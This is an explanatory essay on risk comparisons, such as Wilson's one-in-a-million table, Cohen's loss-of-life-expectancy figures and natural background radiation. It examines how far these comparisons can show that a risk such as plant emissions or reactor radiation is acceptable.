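# Risk comparisons and natural background levels as arguments that a risk is acceptable

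## What a risk comparison claims

A risk comparison states the size of one risk alongside the size of another. Scientists, companies, regulators and campaigners use them to explain dangers that few people can picture from a number alone, such as a small dose of radiation, a trace of pesticide on fruit or the chance of a reactor accident. They also use them to argue. For example, somebody who says that a new risk is smaller than the risk of driving usually wants listeners to conclude that the new risk is acceptable. Writers on risk have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether that conclusion follows.

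In the classic case, residents at a public meeting ask about a toxic substance that a nearby chemical plant releases into the air. The plant manager tells them that the emissions are less dangerous than their drive to the meeting, or than the cigarette some of them smoked during the break. He has said only that one risk is smaller than another. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, the manual for plant managers by Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) that gives this example, warns that the audience will hear two further claims: that the emissions must be more acceptable than driving, and that people who drive or smoke have lost the right to object. The manager may not have intended either claim.

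### The argument, step by step

Getting from the manager's sentence to a verdict on his plant takes three premises.

1. People accept risk A (driving to the meeting).
2. Risk B (the emissions) is no larger than risk A.
3. Size decides acceptability: if one risk is acceptable, so is any other that is no larger.
4. So risk B is acceptable.

The acceptability argument is this inference from "no larger than a risk people already accept" to "acceptable". Speakers seldom state every line of it. The manager states the second line and leaves his listeners to fill in the others.

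The opening premise describes what people do, while the conclusion is a judgment about what they ought to put up with. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "accept" means. The radiation scientist Edward Pochin, quoted in O'Brien's paper on medical risk, *What Are My Chances* (1986), held that people accept risks "whether willingly or unwillingly, whether consciously or not". In that sense everyone accepts every risk they run, including those they would refuse if they knew of them, so their acceptance doesn't show that a risk is acceptable. For the argument to work, acceptance has to mean something closer to consent, where the driver knows roughly how dangerous the trip is, could have stayed at home, and thought the trip worth it. Real drivers often don't meet these conditions. Someone in a town without buses may have no choice but to drive. And most people believe that they drive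 better than average, according to *Facts vs. Fears*, a psychology review by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), so the risk they think they are accepting is smaller than the one in the manager's table.

The claim that the emissions are no more dangerous than the drive assumes that somebody has measured both risks in the same unit and for the same people. Road deaths can be counted, but estimates for a chemical often start from animal experiments. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, from the National Academies Press, points out that a substance which causes cancer in one species often has no demonstrable effect in another. The chapter suggests asking whether the decision would change if an estimate were wrong by a factor of 2, 10 or 100. This test is also useful for the manager's comparison. If his figure for the emissions could be ten times too low, the risk from driving must be more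 than ten times that figure before he can safely say that driving is more dangerous.

Most of the dispute concerns the premise that the size of a risk decides whether it is acceptable. On that premise, it doesn't matter what people get in return for the risk, whether they chose it, whether they can control it, or whether a safer way of doing the same thing exists. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) reject the premise in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, arguing that acceptability depends on more than probabilities and expected deaths. Even people who publish tables of comparisons tend to add a caveat. EMFs.info, a website about electric and magnetic fields, reproduces a table from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that runs from surgery to fairground rides, and adds that we all accept greater risks in things we choose and enjoy.

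The premise also treats each risk in isolation. Suppose forty plants surround the town, each slightly less dangerous than the residents' driving. Each plant would pass the comparison on its own, but together they could impose nearly forty times the risk that the residents accepted when they bought their cars, in addition to the risk from driving.

A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. If the accepted risk was forced on people and brought them little benefit, and the new risk is smaller, freely chosen and more useful, then the smaller size is a good reason to accept the new risk, because the other differences also favor it. In the manager's example, the other differences count against the new risk, because drivers choose the trip, control the car and get where they wanted to go, while the residents did not choose the emissions and cannot turn them off.

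The claim that drivers and smokers have lost their right to object is an appeal to consistency, and it is common outside public meetings. In The Irish Times' *Irrational fear of risk lessens our enjoyment of life*, a writer who works in radiation protection recalls people who asked anxiously about radioactive emissions from Sellafield, the British nuclear site, while smoking. Their worries do look out of proportion, but they could fix that either by giving up cigarettes or by forgetting about Sellafield, and the comparison alone doesn't show which they should do.

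### Stating how large a risk is

In this literature, "risk" combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. In an example from the National Academies Press chapter, an area that suffers a severe hurricane once in 200 years faces the same hazard as one that suffers an equally severe hurricane every 20 years, but a tenth of the risk. Most of the comparisons that follow are between risks of death, so only the likelihood varies.

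A probability per year is the chance that the harm happens within twelve months. NZ Skeptics' *Risky Business* (1998) gives the usual figure for dying on the road as 1 in 8,000, which comes from dividing all traffic deaths by the whole population. It reports a lecture by John Adams, a risk specialist at University College London, who doubted that a table of such averages could guide an individual's decisions.

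A probability per lifetime adds up the chances over every year or occasion on which a person runs the risk. If each occasion carries a chance *p* of death, the chance of dying on one of *n* occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small risks is close to *n* times *p*. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that about one in every 3.5 million car trips in the United States ends in a fatal accident. A driver who makes 40,000 trips in 50 years therefore faces a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million per trip and roughly 1 in 100 over a lifetime.

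A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, a unit introduced by the Stanford professor Ronald Howard. According to King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*, a person incurs about one micromort by travelling 50 miles by car, smoking one cigarette, or living for 20 minutes at age 60. The road-death figure of 1 in 8,000 comes to 125 micromorts a year.

Individual risk is the chance that a given person dies from a particular hazard, usually per year. If a plant's emissions kill, on average, one person every ten years among 100,000 neighbours, the average individual risk is one in a million (one micromort) per year. The risk may be far higher for someone who lives at the plant gate and far lower for someone across town.

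We can test the manager's sentence with these units. Suppose his plant imposes that one micromort a year and a resident drove ten miles to the meeting, which carries a risk of a fifth of a micromort at King's College London's rate. A day of emissions is much safer than the drive. A year of emissions is five times as dangerous as the drive, but still far safer than a year of driving. So the manager can call his plant safer or more dangerous than driving without misstating any figures, depending on which periods he compares.

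A risk ladder is a chart that lists risks or levels of exposure from the largest at the top to the smallest at the bottom. Slovic, Kraus and Covello made a short one for a mock trial about asbestos in a school. It starts with smoking a pack a day for 20 years, at 88,000 deaths per million people, and goes down through diet drinks, chest X-rays and peanut butter to living in a brick house, at 4. Three years at the school come last, at 0.23. It is hard to see a risk at the bottom of such a ladder without concluding that it is acceptable, even though the ladder contains no statement about which risks are acceptable.

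### Perspective, priorities and acceptability

People use the same pair of numbers for different purposes, and Slovic, Kraus and Covello distinguish three: giving perspective, setting priorities and judging which risks are acceptable.

A comparison gives perspective when it helps people grasp how large a number is. Covello, Sandman and Slovic observe that most people know how long three feet is but have no such feel for a lifetime risk of 0.047. A familiar risk can serve as a yardstick. *Risk comparisons and risk communication*, a survey of the practice, lists the assumptions behind this use, including that people find a comparison more meaningful than an absolute probability. That assumption has to be tested by experiment. Logically, this use requires only that the numbers be right and the units match, and it leaves listeners free to form their own opinion of the plant.

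Using a comparison to set priorities requires a stronger claim, that the comparison shows which risks deserve attention first. The physicist Bernard Cohen and I-Sing Lee made that claim for their 1979 catalogue of hazards, and thought society's priorities should roughly follow its ranking. The size of a risk is relevant to its priority but can't determine it alone, because a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may be a worse place to spend money than a small one with a cheap remedy. An official who ranks risks to decide how to spend a budget also needs to know what each remedy costs and how much of the risk it removes.

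Judging whether a risk is acceptable takes the whole argument set out above, including the premise that a risk's size determines its acceptability. Slovic, Kraus and Covello think the boundary between this use and the more modest one of giving perspective is critical, and they note that many speakers cross it. A manager can defend citing the figure for driving if he says he offers it only to show how big the other figure is. If he adds "so there is nothing to worry about", he is also claiming that the risk is acceptable.

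Comparisons can also be used to argue that a risk is unacceptable. A critic may say that a technology is more dangerous than anything a regulator would license, and expect the audience to conclude that it should stop. The critic uses the same kind of reasoning as the manager: people refuse risk A, risk B is at least as large, and size determines acceptability, so B is unacceptable. Companies also have reason to make comparisons that emphasize a danger. Covello, Sandman and Slovic advise a firm that faces a serious risk to admit it and to choose comparisons that show how serious it is. The critic's argument relies on size as much as the manager's does, so a critic who tells the manager that size does not settle acceptability cannot then treat size as decisive against him. The critic has to show that other considerations, such as benefit and consent, also count against the technology, or at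 least do not excuse it.

### From radiation protection to "the kindergarten of risk"

The practice has strong roots in radiation protection. In 1965 F. D. Sowby published "Radiation and Other Risks" in the journal *Health Physics*, with extensive figures for the risk of death per hour of various activities and conditions. Later writers often repeated the result that an hour on a motorcycle is as risky as an hour of being 75 years old. *The acceptance of risk* (Pochin, 1975) brought the subject to readers of the *British Medical Bulletin*. Pochin was a member of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board and represented the country on the United Nations committee that studies the effects of radiation.

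A year later, Mole (1976) cited Sowby and an earlier paper by Pochin in an article titled *Accepting risks for other people*. The title points to a difficulty that tables of risks leave out. A motorcyclist accepts the risk of motorcycling for himself, whereas an official who approves a radiation limit accepts a risk for other people.

The idea reached a mass audience on 23 November 1978, when Lord Rothschild, a British biologist and former government adviser, gave the BBC's annual Richard Dimbleby Lecture. *The Listener* printed the transcript, the BBC published a revised version as the booklet *Risk* (1978), and the *Wall Street Journal* reprinted the lecture the following May. Rothschild thought it pointless to panic about any risk before comparing the risks that worry us "with those that don't, but perhaps should". The words "but perhaps should" make his advice more even-handed than its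 reputation, because they allow for comparisons that raise alarm as well as ones that calm it.

A *Nature* editorial headed "Rothschild's numerate arrogance" called risk comparisons like Rothschild's "the kindergarten of risk". Twelve years later, Slovic, Kraus and Covello conceded that this kind of criticism may have been misplaced, because a new study had found that people rated comparisons between unrelated risks fairly well. They were referring to comparisons carefully framed to give perspective, and they still thought it was flawed to infer from a comparison that a risk is acceptable.

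### Three views

Some writers think comparisons can justify accepting a risk. The physicist Richard Wilson wrote in 1979 that once we have measured our risks we can "compare risks and decide which to accept or reject". On this view, a society makes a mistake if it tolerates one danger while spending heavily to avoid a smaller one, and it can use a table of risks to find such mistakes.

Others hold that comparisons cannot justify accepting a risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argue that comparing hazards is not a procedure for making decisions, since learning that motorcycling and old age are equally risky does not require anyone to draw a particular conclusion. *Understanding Hazards and Risks* gives the reason that people choose between options, each with benefits as well as risks, and never between risks alone.

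The remaining view is that comparisons can inform a decision without justifying it. Its defenders agree that the size of a risk does not determine whether it is acceptable, but they think people decide better when they know whether a risk resembles a cigarette a day or a cigarette in a lifetime. This view is compatible with the previous one, and Slovic has endorsed both. Defenders of the two views disagree mostly about how much a comparison helps once nobody treats it as settling whether a risk is acceptable.

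Several questions divide these views. The deepest is whether acceptability is a property of a risk, which a number could capture, or of a choice among alternatives. Another is which unit to use, since ranking risks per trip may give a different order from ranking them per year. A third, empirical question is whether a comparison leaves its audience better informed, merely reassured, or angry. The last is whether a thousand deaths scattered across a country over a year weigh the same as a thousand deaths in one afternoon, when the average risk to each person is identical.

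## The case for everyday hazards as a scale

Two physicists, Richard Wilson of Harvard and Bernard Cohen of the University of Pittsburgh, did the most to build the case that familiar dangers can show people which new ones to accept. They start from the premise that a chance of one in a million means nothing to most people, but everybody has some experience of cars, cigarettes and peanut butter. Cohen put this most strongly in *Understanding Risk* (1990), a chapter of his book *The Nuclear Energy Option*. He argues that people understand a risk best by comparing it with risks they already know, and that the public needs only a few such comparisons to judge nuclear power. *Energy related disasters and loss of life expectancy* reprints the passage.

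Their other claim is that a society which spends heavily on tiny risks lets people die of larger ones.

### Wilson's one-in-a-million table

Wilson (1979), in *Analyzing the daily risks of life*, listed everyday actions that each raise a person's chance of death by one in a million. Physics Today (1970) had already published a table headed "Risks in Daily Life" in an article about nuclear power stations, but it gave a different death rate for each activity. Wilson fixed the risk and varied the amount of the activity instead, so readers don't have to interpret a probability.

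The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) reprinted 23 of his entries at the back of the manual for plant managers by Covello, Sandman and Slovic. According to CMA's *Appendix B Tables List*, each of these actions adds a one-in-a-million chance of death:

- smoking 1.4 cigarettes (cancer and heart disease)
- drinking half a litre of wine (cirrhosis of the liver)
- spending three hours in a coal mine (accident)
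- travelling ten miles by bicycle or 300 miles by car (accident)
- living for two months in Denver (cancer from cosmic radiation)
- having one chest X-ray in a good hospital (cancer from radiation)
- eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter (liver cancer from aflatoxin, a mould toxin)
- drinking 30 cans of diet soda (cancer from saccharin, an artificial sweetener)
- living for 50 years within five miles of a nuclear power plant (cancer from radiation)

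The table's popularity is easy to understand, because it conveys the size of a risk faster than a lecture on probability would. On these figures, spending a working life near a reactor carries the same risk as smoking between one and two cigarettes.

Speakers use driving more than any other comparison, so its entry is worth checking. Wilson's 300 miles per micromort is six times the distance that King's College London gives. CMA also reprints a table by Wilson and his colleague Edmund Crouch, which puts American road deaths at 240 per million people a year, 42 of them pedestrians. For the other 198 deaths to fit the 300-mile figure, the average American would have to travel nearly 60,000 miles a year by car. At 50 miles per micromort, the distance is a believable 10,000 miles or so. So the table, at least as CMA and the University of Delaware's *Risks That Increase Probability of Death by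 One in a Million* reprint it, makes driving look several times safer than it was. The error doesn't help Wilson's argument, since the reactor would look even better beside a more dangerous car. But the entry has been copied repeatedly without correction, although anybody could have checked it against the death statistics.

### Turning risks into days of life

In *Reactor Accident Risks in Perspective*, Cohen argues that it is irrational to discuss risks without considering how likely they are, but that the public does not understand probability. Instead of giving probabilities, he therefore converts every risk into loss of life expectancy (LLE), the average time by which a risk shortens the lives of those exposed to it.

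The simplest case is a single gamble. Cohen (1985), in *Risks in Our Society*, takes an average 40-year-old, who can expect to live another 34.8 years. If he does something with a 1% chance of killing him at once, he loses on average 1% of 34.8 years, or 127 days. Most hazards last for years and threaten people of every age, so the full calculation adds up the losses over a lifetime:

LLE = Σ *s*(*a*) × *p*(*a*) × *e*(*a*)

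Here *s*(*a*) is the chance that a person is still alive at age *a*, *p*(*a*) is the chance that the hazard kills them at that age, and *e*(*a*) is the number of years they would otherwise have had left.

Suppose a factory exposes each of its neighbours to a one-in-a-million chance of death every year for 50 years. Over that period, each neighbour runs a risk of about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. If each person killed loses 35 years of life, the average loss per neighbour is 35 years divided by 20,000, or about 15 hours.

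The 15 hours is an average over 20,000 neighbours, one of whom dies 35 years early while the rest lose nothing. "Fifteen hours of your life" sounds like a small loss that everybody bears, and some people who would gladly accept that loss might refuse a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying 35 years early. The average is a sound basis for comparing such risks, but a poorer description of what happens to any one person.

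*Catalog of risks* (Cohen and Lee, 1979) applied the method to radiation, accidents, disease, overweight, tobacco, coffee, saccharin, occupations, marital status and much else. It also covered ways of reducing risk, which CMA's copy lists as negative numbers. A smoke alarm adds 10 days of life, air bags add 50 and mobile coronary care units add 125. Cohen published an update in *Health Physics* in 1991 and summarised it for the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) in *How To Rank Risks* (2002). The table below compares some of the old and new figures, with the update's years converted into days.

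| Hazard | Days lost, 1979 | Days lost, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes (men) | 2,250 | about 2,400 |
| Cigarettes (women) | 800 | about 1,420 |
| Heart disease | 2,100 | about 1,610 |
| Cancer | 980 | about 1,240 |
| Stroke | 520 | 250 |
| Homicide | 90 | 93 |
| Drowning | 41 | 24 |
| Falls | 39 | 28 |

The estimate for women who smoke rose by more than three-quarters in twelve years, while the estimate for stroke halved. CMA warns that entries in old tables go out of date either because the risk has changed or because somebody has measured it better, and a reader of the two lists can't tell which happened in each case. But the broad order stayed the same. In both versions, smoking, heart disease and cancer shortened life expectancy by years, and accidents in the home or the water shortened it by weeks.

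The update gives the most prominence to social conditions. Cohen puts living in poverty at 9 years of lost life expectancy, very poor social connections at 9 and staying single at 5. The figure for drowning rests on deaths whose cause is recorded on death certificates, whereas the figure for staying single is a difference in life expectancy between two groups, who may also differ in health and income. Cohen correctly writes that poor social connections "correlate" with the loss, but his bar chart lists correlations and causes in the same column.

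Cohen meant the list to show where nuclear power ranks on it. He used estimates from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the leading critics of the industry. If all American electricity came from reactors, the average American would lose 0.04 days of life expectancy by the NRC's estimates and 1.5 days by the critics'. In the same 1990 table, road accidents shortened life expectancy by 180 days. For a regular smoker, the nuclear programme would be as dangerous as smoking one extra cigarette every 15 years by the NRC's estimates, or one every three months by the critics'.

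The best part of the argument was its use of the opponents' own number. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 40, but even the higher one is less than a hundredth of the figure for road accidents, so the ranking doesn't depend on who is right about reactors. Cohen claimed that such comparisons involved no personal opinion, only simple mathematics, and that is nearly true of the ranking. But he also wrote that the comparisons had convinced him that nuclear power was "acceptably safe with lots of room to spare". That conclusion requires the premise that the size of a risk decides whether it is acceptable, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

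### The argument from consistency

Wilson's *Regulating Environmental Hazards*, published in *Regulation* about twenty years after his table, gives the fullest version of the policy argument. He begins with speed limits. A car moving at one mile an hour can kill a person by pinning him to a wall, so no speed above zero is perfectly safe. People still accept a limit of 30 miles an hour on a residential street because they also want to get somewhere. If a pollutant has no harmless dose, regulators likewise have to pick a practical limit.

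American agencies often chose a very strict limit on risk. They defined a "virtually safe dose" of a carcinogen as the amount that would cause one additional cancer among a million people who took it every day of their lives. Wilson compares this with Americans' lifetime risks from everyday hazards: 1 in 80 of dying in a motor vehicle, 1 in 120 of dying in an accident at home, and 1 in 3,000 of electrocution. "A hazard is a hazard, regardless of its type," he writes, and he calls the attempt to hold chemicals to one in a million arbitrary and capricious.

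So far this is the acceptability argument again, and one can object that drivers choose to drive and benefit from it. But Wilson ends up recommending a rule based on the cost of safety. Regulators should require a protective measure if it costs less than some fixed sum per statistical life saved (one expected death prevented), and he suggests $4 million. By that standard, the NRC's rules for reactor waste were far too strict, because a study by the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis put their cost at $800 million per life saved. Capping the waste heaps of uranium mines was well worth the money at first, at about $500,000 per life, but not when the government extended the programme to remote mines at a billion dollars per life.

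The same rule can also require more regulation. Wilson and some other specialists estimated that air pollution killed about 50,000 Americans a year. At $4 million per death, the country should have been willing to spend around $200 billion a year on cleaner air, far more than it was spending. Wilson's choice to raise this example suggests that he was not just trying to excuse industry.

Published cost estimates suggest that the inconsistency was large. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995) gathered economic analyses of measures that prevent early death in the United States and adjusted them to common definitions where they could. The 587 measures ranged from those that save more money than they cost to those that cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical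 measures, $48,000 for measures against injuries, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. If these medians are taken at face value, the money needed to save one year of life by controlling toxic substances would save about 147 years through medicine.

This needs some qualification. A median is a poor guide to what the next dollar would buy, since the cheapest medical measures may already reach everyone who needs them. The owners of a factory may also keep the money saved on a filter, so it may never reach a hospital. Individual entries need checking too. A summary by the think tank NCPA gives $5.4 million per year of life for controls on radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants, which is at least possible, since the controls cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade. The summary also gives $2.8 million per year of life for seat belts on a small share of school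 buses, based on a cost of $1.6 million a year and one child saved a year. That can't be right, because a child who survives gains decades, so each year of life must cost much less than $1.6 million.

Even with these discounts, a gap of more than a hundredfold between medians is hard to explain away, and the argument from cost is the strongest on Wilson's side. Unlike the argument about driving and cigarettes, it does not depend on the claim that people must accept a small risk because they accept a larger one. It ranks remedies by what they achieve for the money, so a tiny risk would still be worth remedying if the remedy were very cheap.

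Cohen's comparison of nuclear power with coal has the same merit, because coal and uranium are two ways of making the same electricity. *Radiation Pollution and Cancer* (Cohen, 1982) gives 0.02 accident deaths for each year that a large reactor runs, based on the NRC's estimates, or 2.4 based on those of the Union of Concerned Scientists. It puts deaths from air pollution from a coal plant of the same size at 20 a year. If these figures are anywhere near right, more people die when a country rejects reactors out of fear and burns coal instead. Cohen says that each coal plant built in place of a nuclear one condemns many hundreds of people to an early death.

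### Counted deaths and modelled deaths

Cohen wrote four years before Chernobyl, when by his account no reactor had melted down, so both accident estimates came from models. Much of the data behind everyday risk tables has the same weakness. Nobody can count deaths from chest X-rays the way police count road deaths, because a cancer caused by radiation looks the same as any other.

Cohen illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical group of 10,000 men who have each received an extra radiation dose of 100 millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights dose by its expected harm to the body. Without the extra dose, we would expect about 22 cases of leukaemia among them over 25 years, and chance alone moves that number up or down by nearly 5. The extra dose should add 2.5 cases. No study of such a group could detect that increase with any confidence, and ordinary differences in leukaemia rates between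 American states are enough to hide it.

Scientists therefore estimate the risk of small doses from people who received far larger ones, such as 24,000 survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, whose average dose was about 1,300 mSv and who had developed about 120 extra cancers by 1974. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. Cohen (1980) argues in *The Cancer Risk from Low-Level Radiation* that the model is more likely to overstate the danger of small doses than to understate it, though he reports that experts disagree widely about how much.

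Econlib describes how regulators estimated some chemical risks. They assumed a person who lives within 200 metres of the plant for 70 years, stays outdoors all day, and gets cancer as readily as animals bred to be susceptible and given doses thousands of times higher. Such an estimate is a deliberate upper limit, while the figure for driving is an average of recorded outcomes.

In his later tables, Wilson distinguishes between risks calculated from records and risks whose dose-response relation is uncertain. He thinks the first are right to within a factor of about 2. For the second, he allows a factor of 3 or more, plus the unknown error of the extrapolation. He also notes that studies of human populations can't in practice detect a lifetime risk below 1.5%, which is 15,000 times a risk of one in a million.

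The modelled estimates have also changed. In 1982 Cohen expected one fatal cancer for every 80,000 mSv of total dose across everyone exposed. The calculations in Wilson's article imply one for every 20,000 mSv. The estimated danger of a given dose had therefore quadrupled in less than two decades, and so had every entry for X-rays, Denver and reactors. Estimates for peanut butter differ too. At Wilson's rate, eating a tablespoon a day for 70 years carries a risk of about 640 in a million. If a death from cancer shortens life by about 13 years, as Cohen's figures for all cancers imply, that risk equals about three days of lost life, compared with 1.1 days in Cohen's 1990 table.

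Even Wilson's list of risks calculated from records includes one that doesn't belong there, the risk of being hit by a meteorite. He puts it at 1 in 25,000 over a lifetime, or about 1 in 2 million a year. A 1980 table in CMA's collection gives 1 in 100 billion a year, which is about 50,000 times lower. Wilson probably included the very rare impact that would kill much of humanity, which Cohen expects about once in a million years. Including it may be sensible, but there are no recorded deaths from such an impact, so its risk can't be calculated from records.

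CMA fairly concludes from such problems that a somewhat inaccurate figure can still be useful when two risks differ by factors of 10 or 100. It also matters which side of the comparison the doubtful figure is on. Suppose a speaker compares the modelled risk of a plant's emissions with the risk of driving. If the model exaggerates, the plant is even safer than the speaker claims, and the conclusion stands. But if the modelled risk is the yardstick, as when a speaker says that living near a reactor is no worse than eating peanut butter, exaggeration undermines the reassurance, because the reactor may be more dangerous than the peanut butter.

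### What happened to saccharin

Saccharin appears in most of these tables. Wilson lists 30 cans of diet soda as a one-in-a-million risk, and Cohen and Lee estimate that diet drinks shorten life by two days. A popular list, Discover's *A Fistful of Risks*, gives a loss of nine seconds for each diet drink and twelve minutes for each cigarette, with the sensible warning that it would be silly to take such figures literally. Nine seconds a can adds up to two days for someone who drinks one a day for 53 years, which matches Cohen and Lee's figure. This agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, since all the estimates could be based on the same experiments.

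In those experiments, rats developed bladder tumours after eating very large amounts of saccharin. In 2000 the US National Toxicology Program took the sweetener off the federal list of suspected carcinogens, after concluding that the tumours arose through a mechanism not expected to operate in people. The decision does not prove that saccharin carries no risk, but it removes the main reason for thinking that 30 cans carried a one-in-a-million risk.

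This helped Wilson's side in one common use of the number. *Determining Risks with Statistics*, a 1985 article, complained that the public smokes billions of cigarettes a year yet bans an artificial sweetener over a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. If saccharin was harmless, people who feared it while they smoked had their priorities even more wrong than the table showed. But anyone who had told an audience that a chest X-ray was no worse than 30 cans of diet soda had compared a real dose of radiation with something that may not have been dangerous at all.

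The saccharin entry is still in use, although the evidence behind it no longer supports it. King's College London's teaching page on radiation lists saccharin in diet drinks at two days, in the same column as road accidents at 207 days, with no note for students that the first number came from rats and the second from death records. When people copy these tables, they tend to drop the qualifications first. CMA noticed this in 1988 and printed a warning under most of its tables that using the data for comparisons could damage the user's credibility.

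### Micromorts and microlives

Current tables still use Wilson's fixed unit, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which Ronald Howard named the micromort. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* puts running a marathon at 7 micromorts and having a general anaesthetic at 10. Statisticians get such figures by dividing the deaths during an activity by the number of people who took part. Wilson's table gave one figure for everybody, but according to the article, the result depends on the age, sex and country of the people counted.

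The larger correction concerns delayed harm. Wilson listed a bicycle crash alongside a cancer that comes decades later, although the crash kills at once and the cancer may take only the last few years of a long life. Scientific American gives a cigarette 0.21 micromorts, less than a third of Wilson's figure, and says the unit leaves out smoking's long-term damage. The statistician David Spiegelhalter introduced the microlife, half an hour of life expectancy, to measure such damage. A million microlives is about 57 years, roughly the adult life a young person has ahead. Two hours of television a day might take away one microlife, and a 20-minute walk adds about two.

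The microlife divides Cohen's measure into small units. It suits habits better than the micromort does, because the effects of habits accumulate in the body. A cyclist who gets home safely carries no risk over from the ride, and Scientific American describes the micromort count as dropping back to zero. That is true of past rides, but someone deciding whether to commute by bicycle for the next ten years still has to add up the risks of all the rides.

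The method for estimating microlives is also more careful. Dividing the gap in life expectancy between smokers and non-smokers by the number of cigarettes smoked gives a loss of about 15 minutes per cigarette. But many smokers also exercise less and have other unhealthy habits, so smoking accounts for only part of the gap. Studies that followed people for decades, including some who quit, let researchers separate the effect of smoking from the effects of those habits, which lowers the estimate slightly. Cohen's five-year figure for staying single would need the same adjustment before anyone could attribute it to being unmarried.

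## The case for natural background radiation as a yardstick

Natural background radiation is harder to dismiss as a comparison for the risk from a reactor than smoking or driving, which critics can call different kinds of danger. Everyone receives ionising radiation from rock, radon gas, food and outer space. It damages cells in the same way as radiation from a reactor, scientists measure both in the same unit, and nobody chooses to be exposed to either. Defenders of nuclear power therefore often argue that an added dose is acceptable if it is small compared with the dose people get from nature.

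### How large the natural dose is

Scientists calculate a dose in millisieverts (mSv) from the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue. They weight this energy because some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy, and some organs develop cancer more easily. A sievert is 1,000 mSv, and a millirem, an older unit that American regulators still use, is 0.01 mSv.

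Los Alamos Science (1995) puts the world's average natural dose at 2.38 mSv a year, based on United Nations estimates from 1993.

| Source | mSv a year | Variation by place |
|---|---|---|
| Radon | 1.30 | large |
| Gamma rays from rock and soil | 0.46 | large |
| Cosmic rays | 0.39 | large |
| Radioactive elements in the body, mainly potassium-40 | 0.23 | small |

According to the article, differences of up to a factor of two are common, and differences of up to a factor of ten "are not that rare". Diet may matter more than the last row suggests. In *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides*, Murakami, Nakatani and Oki (2016) put Japan's natural dose at 2.1 mSv a year, of which about 1 mSv comes from food. The dose from food alone is more than four times the world average dose from radioactive elements in the body.

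In the United States, the NRC limits the dose to a member of the public to 1 mSv a year, counting only what licensed users of radioactive material add to background. Workers may receive 50 mSv a year. The NRC chose the worker limit in 1991 so that a radiation worker's risk of fatal cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation.

To turn doses into deaths, regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which gives the added risk of cancer *R* from a dose *D* as:

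*R* = *k* × *D*

For fatal cancer, the NRC uses a *k* of 5% per sievert, which it calls widely accepted and likely conservative. At that rate, a dose of 1 mSv carries a risk of 50 in a million, or 50 micromorts.

### The argument at its best

People have always lived with natural radiation. Cohen estimated that residents of Colorado, Wyoming and New Mexico receive tens of millisieverts more over a lifetime than the average American. Hardly anybody considers this before moving to Denver for a job, and nobody accuses the employer of endangering them. If a reactor adds less to its neighbours' dose than such a move would, it seems inconsistent to tolerate the move and forbid the reactor.

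Comparing a reactor with background radiation also avoids a problem with comparing it to driving. The estimates of *k*, the risk per millisievert, that Cohen and Wilson used differ by a factor of four, so the reactor's risk relative to driving can vary fourfold depending on which estimate is chosen. But if the risks from the reactor and from background are both *k* times a small dose, *k* cancels out of their ratio. A reactor that adds a hundredth of the background dose then adds a hundredth of the background risk, whatever the value of *k*.

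Comparison with natural background radiation puts the dose from food in Fukushima in perspective. Murakami and colleagues estimated that, nearly five years after the accident, radioactive caesium in the local diet was adding 0.0016 mSv a year. That is less than a thousandth of Japan's natural dose, and even under LNT the added risk is less than a tenth of a micromort a year.

In 1978, Howard Adler and Alvin Weinberg turned the argument into a rule by proposing to base the limit on artificial radiation on how much natural background varies from place to place, instead of on its average. Statisticians usually measure such variation by the standard deviation. If natural doses follow a bell curve, about one person in six gets a dose more than one standard deviation above the average. A reactor that added one standard deviation to an average resident's dose would therefore raise it to a level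 that about a sixth of the population already exceeds naturally.

Such a rule is attractive because nobody has to know how dangerous a small dose is before setting the limit. For the same reason, the limit has no particular connection with harm. A country with mountains and uranium-rich granite would get a looser limit than a flat one, although its people are no better at withstanding radiation. Including radon would loosen the limit further, because radon levels vary so much. Geology also can't determine whether the allowance should be one standard deviation rather than half or twice that, because the choice is a judgment about what people should put up with.

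The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations the NRC has largely followed, also took background into account when it recommended a public limit of 1 mSv a year. Natural sources other than radon give about the same dose (1.08 mSv in the table above). But the ICRP also wants operators to reduce doses below the limit where they reasonably can, which would make little sense if a dose were acceptable simply because nature produces a similar one.

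Popular writers use a much smaller yardstick, the banana equivalent dose, which is the dose from the potassium-40 in one banana. It is a good way to show that something radioactive can be safe to eat. It is misleading as a unit of risk, because the body keeps its potassium nearly constant by getting rid of the surplus. Someone who eats a banana every day therefore carries almost the same amount of potassium-40 as someone who never eats one. Swallowed radioactive caesium, by contrast, adds to a person's dose until it decays or leaves the body.

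### If background radiation kills people

The argument from background assumes that natural radiation does little harm, but LNT implies that it does a fair amount. Someone who receives 1 mSv a year for 70 years accumulates 70 mSv, which at 5% per sievert means a 0.35% chance of fatal cancer, or 3.5 deaths per 1,000 people. The world-average background of 2.38 mSv a year gives about 8 deaths per 1,000. The NRC cites a similar estimate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which put the maximum lifetime risk from background at about 1 in 100. Roughly 200 of every 1,000 Americans die of cancer, so the world-average background would account for about one cancer death in 24.

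On these figures, "no worse than background" is not very reassuring. If everyone in a country of 100 million people received an extra 1 mSv a year, about 5,000 of them would die of it each year, although no doctor could tell which 5,000 and the country's cancer statistics would barely change.

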